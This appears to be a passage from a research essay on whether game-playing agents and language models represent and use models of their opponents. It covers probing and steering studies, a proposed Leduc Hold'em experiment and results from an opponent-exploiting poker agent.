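A player who chose uniformly at random would have a regret of 1. Riemer and colleagues report that their first tests produced roughly equal numbers of rocks, papers and scissors, which is the equilibrium mixture, and they regard this as a profound lack of theory of mind. Measured against the value of the game, though, the equilibrium mixture has no regret. Equal counts alone don't make play safe, because a player who cycles through the three actions in order also uses them equally often, and an observant opponent could win every round.

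A player can also have some functional theory of mind without predicting anything. An Exp3 player is one example, because the definition of functional theory of mind doesn't require an explicit model of the opponent.

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) reports a similar gap within newer language models. Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and gpt-oss played repeated games with two actions per player against opponents with fixed strategies. Probes recovered the opponent's strategy from the models' activations more accurately than the models could state it. In about 95 percent of games, the best response to the decoded strategy would have earned more than the model's own play.

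Sobotka and colleagues also trained a predictor on the raw record of play, and it estimated the opponent's strategy nearly as well as the probe did, so the decoded strategy may not be a policy model, although it looks like one. The predictor's success is unsurprising, since a tally of past actions is a good estimate of a fixed strategy. Steering the activations towards a different strategy moved the models' play in the expected direction in about 70 percent of trials, compared with 50 percent by chance, so the models make some use of the information, but not much. In a three-player version of Kuhn poker, probes also recovered information about an opponent's hidden card, but steering gpt-oss towards a stronger card worked only about half the time, no better than chance.

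Most of these games were not zero-sum, and the models learned mainly from text rather than from play. The results are good evidence that decoding an opponent's strategy doesn't establish that a player acts on it, but they are weak evidence about what self-play would produce.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Existing studies vary the game, the training task and the opponents all at once. A better experiment would change only the opponents. Leduc Hold'em would be suitable, because it has hidden cards and is small enough for exact calculations of exploitability and best responses. The experiment could work as follows:

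1. Take one recurrent network design that carries its memory from hand to hand within a match. Train some copies by self-play and others against a varied population of weak, fixed opponents, for the same number of hands.
2. Measure each agent's exploitability and its earnings against weak opponents it has never met.
3. Feed every network the same recorded matches, so that differences in their activations cannot come from differences in how they played.
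4. Train identical probes to recover the opponent's hidden card and how often it folds, calls and raises. Compare them with probes of the raw inputs and of an untrained network.
5. In the middle of a match, replace the agent's memory of its current opponent with its memory of a different one, and see whether its play changes to suit the other opponent.

Three explanations predict different results for the self-play agent:

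| Explanation | Probes for the opponent's habits | Effect of exchanging memories |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to play well produces a policy model | Beat the controls | Play changes to suit the other opponent |
| A policy model appears only when it is useful | Do no better than the controls | Little or none |
| Memory keeps a record of habits as a by-product | Beat the controls | Little or none |

All three predict that the agent trained against weak opponents will represent their habits and use them. Another group of agents could train against opponents that have different habits but call for the same best response. Like the cook who couldn't direct its partner, these agents would encounter varied behavior but have no reason to respond to it. If they still represented their opponents' habits as well as the other population-trained agents did, the usefulness of representing habits would not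 explain why agents do it.

In Kuhn poker, suppose an agent trained against weak opponents is playing someone who folds every jack to a bet. If the researchers replaced its memory of this opponent with its memory of one who always calls with a jack, it should start betting queens. A self-play agent might also respond to the exchange, by moving from the minimax strategy with a = 0 to the one with a = 1/3, which is no more exploitable. The researchers would therefore need to calculate its exploitability with each memory, and could not assume that an agent with low exploitability ignores its opponent.

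Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026), in *AlphaExploitem*, have already done part of the behavioural half. Their agent has a component that reads the record of earlier hands against the same opponent. It trained against a league of strong past versions, a wider collection of past versions and a set of deliberately weak players. The researchers then hid the record from the finished agent. Its average winnings per hand, in big blinds, were:

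| Game and opponents | With the record | Without the record |
|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker, weak players from training | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| Kuhn poker, new players | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Leduc Hold'em, weak players from training | 1.10 | 0.54 |
| Leduc Hold'em, new players | 1.16 | 0.52 |

The agent clearly uses what it has seen of its opponent, and in Leduc Hold'em it still nearly broke even against an equilibrium strategy. A comparison agent trained only in the league earned about 0.5 against the first group of weak players in the same game, but it had no component for reading earlier hands, so the comparison can't show whether self-play alone would have taught an agent to use them. Murgoci and colleagues also did not probe either agent's activations.

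If probes found a model of the opponent's policy in a self-play agent, researchers would still need to intervene to learn whether the agent's safety depended on that model. They could remove the decodable information from the agent's memory and recalculate its exploitability. If the exploitability stayed the same, the agent would have learned a model of its opponent that it did not need to secure the value of the game.
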